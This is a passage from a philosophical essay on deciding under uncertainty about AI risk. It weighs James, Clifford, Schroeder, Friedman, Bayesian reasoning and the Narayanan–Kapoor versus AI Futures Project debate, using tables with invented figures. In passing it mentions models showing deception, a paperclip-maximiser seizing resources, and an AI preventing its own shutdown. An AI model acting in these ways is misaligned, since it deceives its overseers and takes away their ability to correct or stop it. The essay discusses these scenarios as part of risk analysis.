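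A calculation shows when each of them is right. Let G be what people gain by going ahead with a safe system, compared with holding back, and let L be what they lose if it proves unsafe. Going ahead is worthwhile if one's credence that the system is safe is above L/(L + G). Multiplying both G and L by a thousand does not change this threshold. Higher stakes require more confidence only when the possible loss grows by a larger factor than the possible gain.

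The table uses invented figures for a company whose directors have a credence of 0.9 that their system is safe.

| Decision | Gain if safe | Loss if unsafe | Credence needed | Expected value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial that the company can stop | 1 | 5 | 83% | +0.4 |
| Irreversible launch | 100 | 10,000 | 99% | −910 |
| Irreversible launch when holding back would be equally disastrous | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | +8,000 |

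The directors should run the trial but not launch, and the same view of the system supports both decisions. The first row assumes that a small trial can't do the full damage. James's attitude fits the third row, where hesitating does as much harm as being wrong. A developer who claims to be in that position has to show that something as bad as an AI catastrophe will happen without the launch, and losing a few months to a competitor is rarely that bad.

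On Schroeder's original account, the directors might be entitled to believe that the system is safe while they discuss the trial, but lose that right when they turn to the launch. This is awkward for a board with both items on one agenda. Schroeder later gave up part of the account. Replying to the philosopher Andy Mueller in *The Epistemic Consequences of Forced Choice* (2017), he writes that "forced action does not require belief". Hannah only needs to be more confident about one branch than about the other, so the downside of not forming a belief gives her little or no reason to form one.

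If that is right, James's last premise fails for most decisions about AI, because a person who suspends judgment can still act on a credence and so loses very little. Schroeder also holds that we have a reason not to believe something now if much better evidence is available. A director who expects important test results next week has that reason, even if the evidence so far is encouraging.

### Keeping a question open

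In *Why Suspend Judging?*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2017) argues that suspending judgment is an attitude towards a question, and that a person has it exactly when they are inquiring into that question. Lacking a belief either way isn't enough, since a rock neither believes nor disbelieves that AI is dangerous, but it hasn't suspended judgment. The person needn't be working on the question at the time. A detective who has run out of leads is still suspending judgment about how the thief escaped if she would pay attention to a new clue. Friedman points out that we suspend a football match because of rain only if we plan to resume it; otherwise we cancel it.

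By this standard, a minister who says nobody knows where AI is heading and then stops paying attention has probably dropped the question instead of suspending judgment about it. Friedman also thinks there is something wrong with inquiring into a question whose answer you already know, though she allows that double-checking can be sensible in other respects. So if a company says it knows its model is safe but keeps investigating whether it is, it may not really regard the matter as settled, or the investigation may be for show.

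Some questions should be dropped because they rest on a false assumption. If you know that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari, you shouldn't suspend judgment about what colour it was. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so for them the question of when it will arrive may be one to drop. The AI Futures Project answers that the same reasoning could show that no machine is larger than a person. No single scale ranks a long, thin snake or a hot-air balloon against a human body, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person. Someone who can't decide which side is right can suspend judgment about whether the concept makes sense. They can still ask whether an AI system could prevent people from switching it off, because that question doesn't depend on the concept of superintelligence.

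Other philosophers object that Friedman ties suspension too closely to inquiry. Flamini (2024) argues that what we call suspending judgment can be a mental act compatible with belief. On an account like this, a director could still believe a model is safe while suspending judgment during an audit, much as a juror sets aside a private opinion. That may be the most anyone can ask of people who have spent years building the system.

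Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something like Friedman's attitude as public policy. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that policymakers should help reduce uncertainty rather than leave that to experts. Governments would fund research into how criminals actually use AI, which people know surprisingly little about. They would monitor AI's uses and failures directly, because the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports and misses what journalists don't cover. They would also fund joint studies by researchers who disagree, and consider how much evidence each policy would produce. For example, releasing models openly lets more researchers study their risks, while keeping them closed may make it easier to monitor their use.

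This policy doesn't require anyone to be neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor have their own definite forecast, and a government can investigate a question even if most of its officials have already made up their minds about it. But officials have to choose which evidence to collect, and that choice can favour one side. The essay puts most weight on what happens when people use AI. If the main danger comes from systems that a company runs internally, a government could collect excellent data on fraud and hospital errors and still miss that danger.

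### Whether a speculative risk deserves less weight

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous harm that nobody intended, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines a risk as speculative if we don't know whether it is zero and could find out through further research. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements showed which. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor think an analyst who puts the probability of nuclear war over the next decade at 10% is uncertain because the future is open, and more observations probably won't remove that uncertainty.

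Narayanan and Kapoor think research could show whether misalignment can cause a catastrophe. In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give a system that much power before it had proved reliable in less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never be given more power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem.

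Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters lack past cases and precise models to work from, and they often disagree by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. People also disagree about values, and someone who counts every future life that extinction would prevent can justify almost anything. Finally, they hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Better forecasts wouldn't fully answer that objection, because it is about what a government owes the citizens it restricts.

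An earlier essay from AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, admits that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a danger, it may be too late. But it adds that governments have to set priorities, and that they don't worry much about an alien invasion.

The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction between speculative risks and others makes no sense. Nobody has an objective probability of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war, like that of an AI catastrophe, at 0% or 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take the erosion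 of social trust by AI seriously, though nobody has a precise model of that.

The project's more important objection is that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. Its example is the debate about Covid in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others said this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. The project concludes that governments should have acted on their best guess, because certainty was likely to come too late. It acknowledges that other alarms, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, came to nothing.

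Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify giving the danger less weight. Suppose an official thinks the risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 20%. For a decision that can't wait, this is the same as a 10% risk. The uncertainty gives the official more reason to pay for research, which might show which figure is right, but no reason to assume in the meantime that the risk is zero. Astronomers facing a 2% chance of an asteroid strike kept measuring, with seven years left before the possible impact, and didn't treat the chance as zero while they did so.

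The comparison with aliens is a fair warning against taking every conceivable danger seriously, and governments should have some evidence of a danger before they spend public money on it. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception occurs in current models, and nobody has that kind of evidence for an alien invasion. Their argument about deployment also assumes that companies are careful. The AI Futures Project points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an update that the project describes as untested. Offensive posts are far from a catastrophe, but they show that a company can release a system to a very large audience before it has proved reliable.

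### Acting on a range of probabilities

A Bayesian, someone who assigns credences (degrees of confidence) and revises them by the rules of probability, can handle much of this without settling on a belief about the future of AI. The Bayesian estimates how likely each outcome is and takes the action with the highest expected value. But an exact number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. You might assign 50% both to a coin landing heads and to AI research continuing to accelerate, even though you know the coin well and may have no idea what AI research will do.

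Some philosophers therefore allow imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Friedman mentions an account on which suspending judgment is just having such a credence, though she prefers her own account. A range is more honest, but it doesn't always settle what to do. Suppose a legislator thinks the chance that some AI decision is momentous is between 10% and 40%. With the illustrative figures used earlier for American policies, early government access was worthwhile above 4% if it prevented a twentieth of the expected loss, so she should support it. A broad ban in the United States alone was worthwhile only above 80%, so she should oppose it. A broad ban that other countries joined was worthwhile only above 33%, which is inside her range, so her credence doesn't determine whether she should support it.

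She could adopt a cautious rule and reject any policy that would be expected to do more harm than good at some point in the range. An example adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga shows how this can go wrong. One programme gains 15 if AI research accelerates and loses 10 if it doesn't, and another gains 15 if research doesn't accelerate and loses 10 if it does. Together they gain 5 whatever happens. If her credence in acceleration runs from 10% to 80%, the first programme could have an expected value as low as −7.5 and the second as low as −5. If she considers them one at a time, she rejects both and gives up a guaranteed gain of 5.

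Officials can also act without exact numbers by choosing robust policies, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Such policies help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions prove wrong. This approach works well for measures such as better early-warning systems, but doing nothing has to pass the same test. If AI is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project fears, leaving companies alone isn't robust. Sometimes no available policy will be, and an official then has to weigh rough probabilities against stakes to decide which mistake would be worse.

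### Suspending belief without delaying action

The table applies each of these positions to a company that has weak evidence about whether its new system is safe.

| Position | What the directors should believe | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| James | They may believe what they hope only if evidence can't settle the question and the option is living, forced and momentous | They may act on the belief, at their own risk |
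| Clifford | They should suspend judgment | They should act on probabilities, especially where acting safely brings evidence |
| Schroeder in 2017 | They should withhold belief if error would be costly or much better evidence is available | They can act on their credences |
| Friedman | They should suspend judgment if they have reason to pursue the question | They should stay open to evidence, which doesn't settle whether to launch |
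| Bayesian with exact credences | They need a credence but no belief | They should choose the highest expected value, which may mean waiting |
| Bayesian with imprecise credences | They should keep a range of credences | They should act where the whole range agrees, and need a further rule elsewhere |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They should expect to control it as they would other technology, without putting a number on catastrophe | They should test it in less important work first and monitor it in use |
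| AI Futures Project | They should make a best guess, however rough | They should not treat uncertainty as a sign of safety |

A company's directors may be sincerely undecided about letting AI take over its research while their engineers hand over a little more of the work every week. In that case, suspending judgment does not delay the handover. To delay it, the directors would have to halt it until they had decided.
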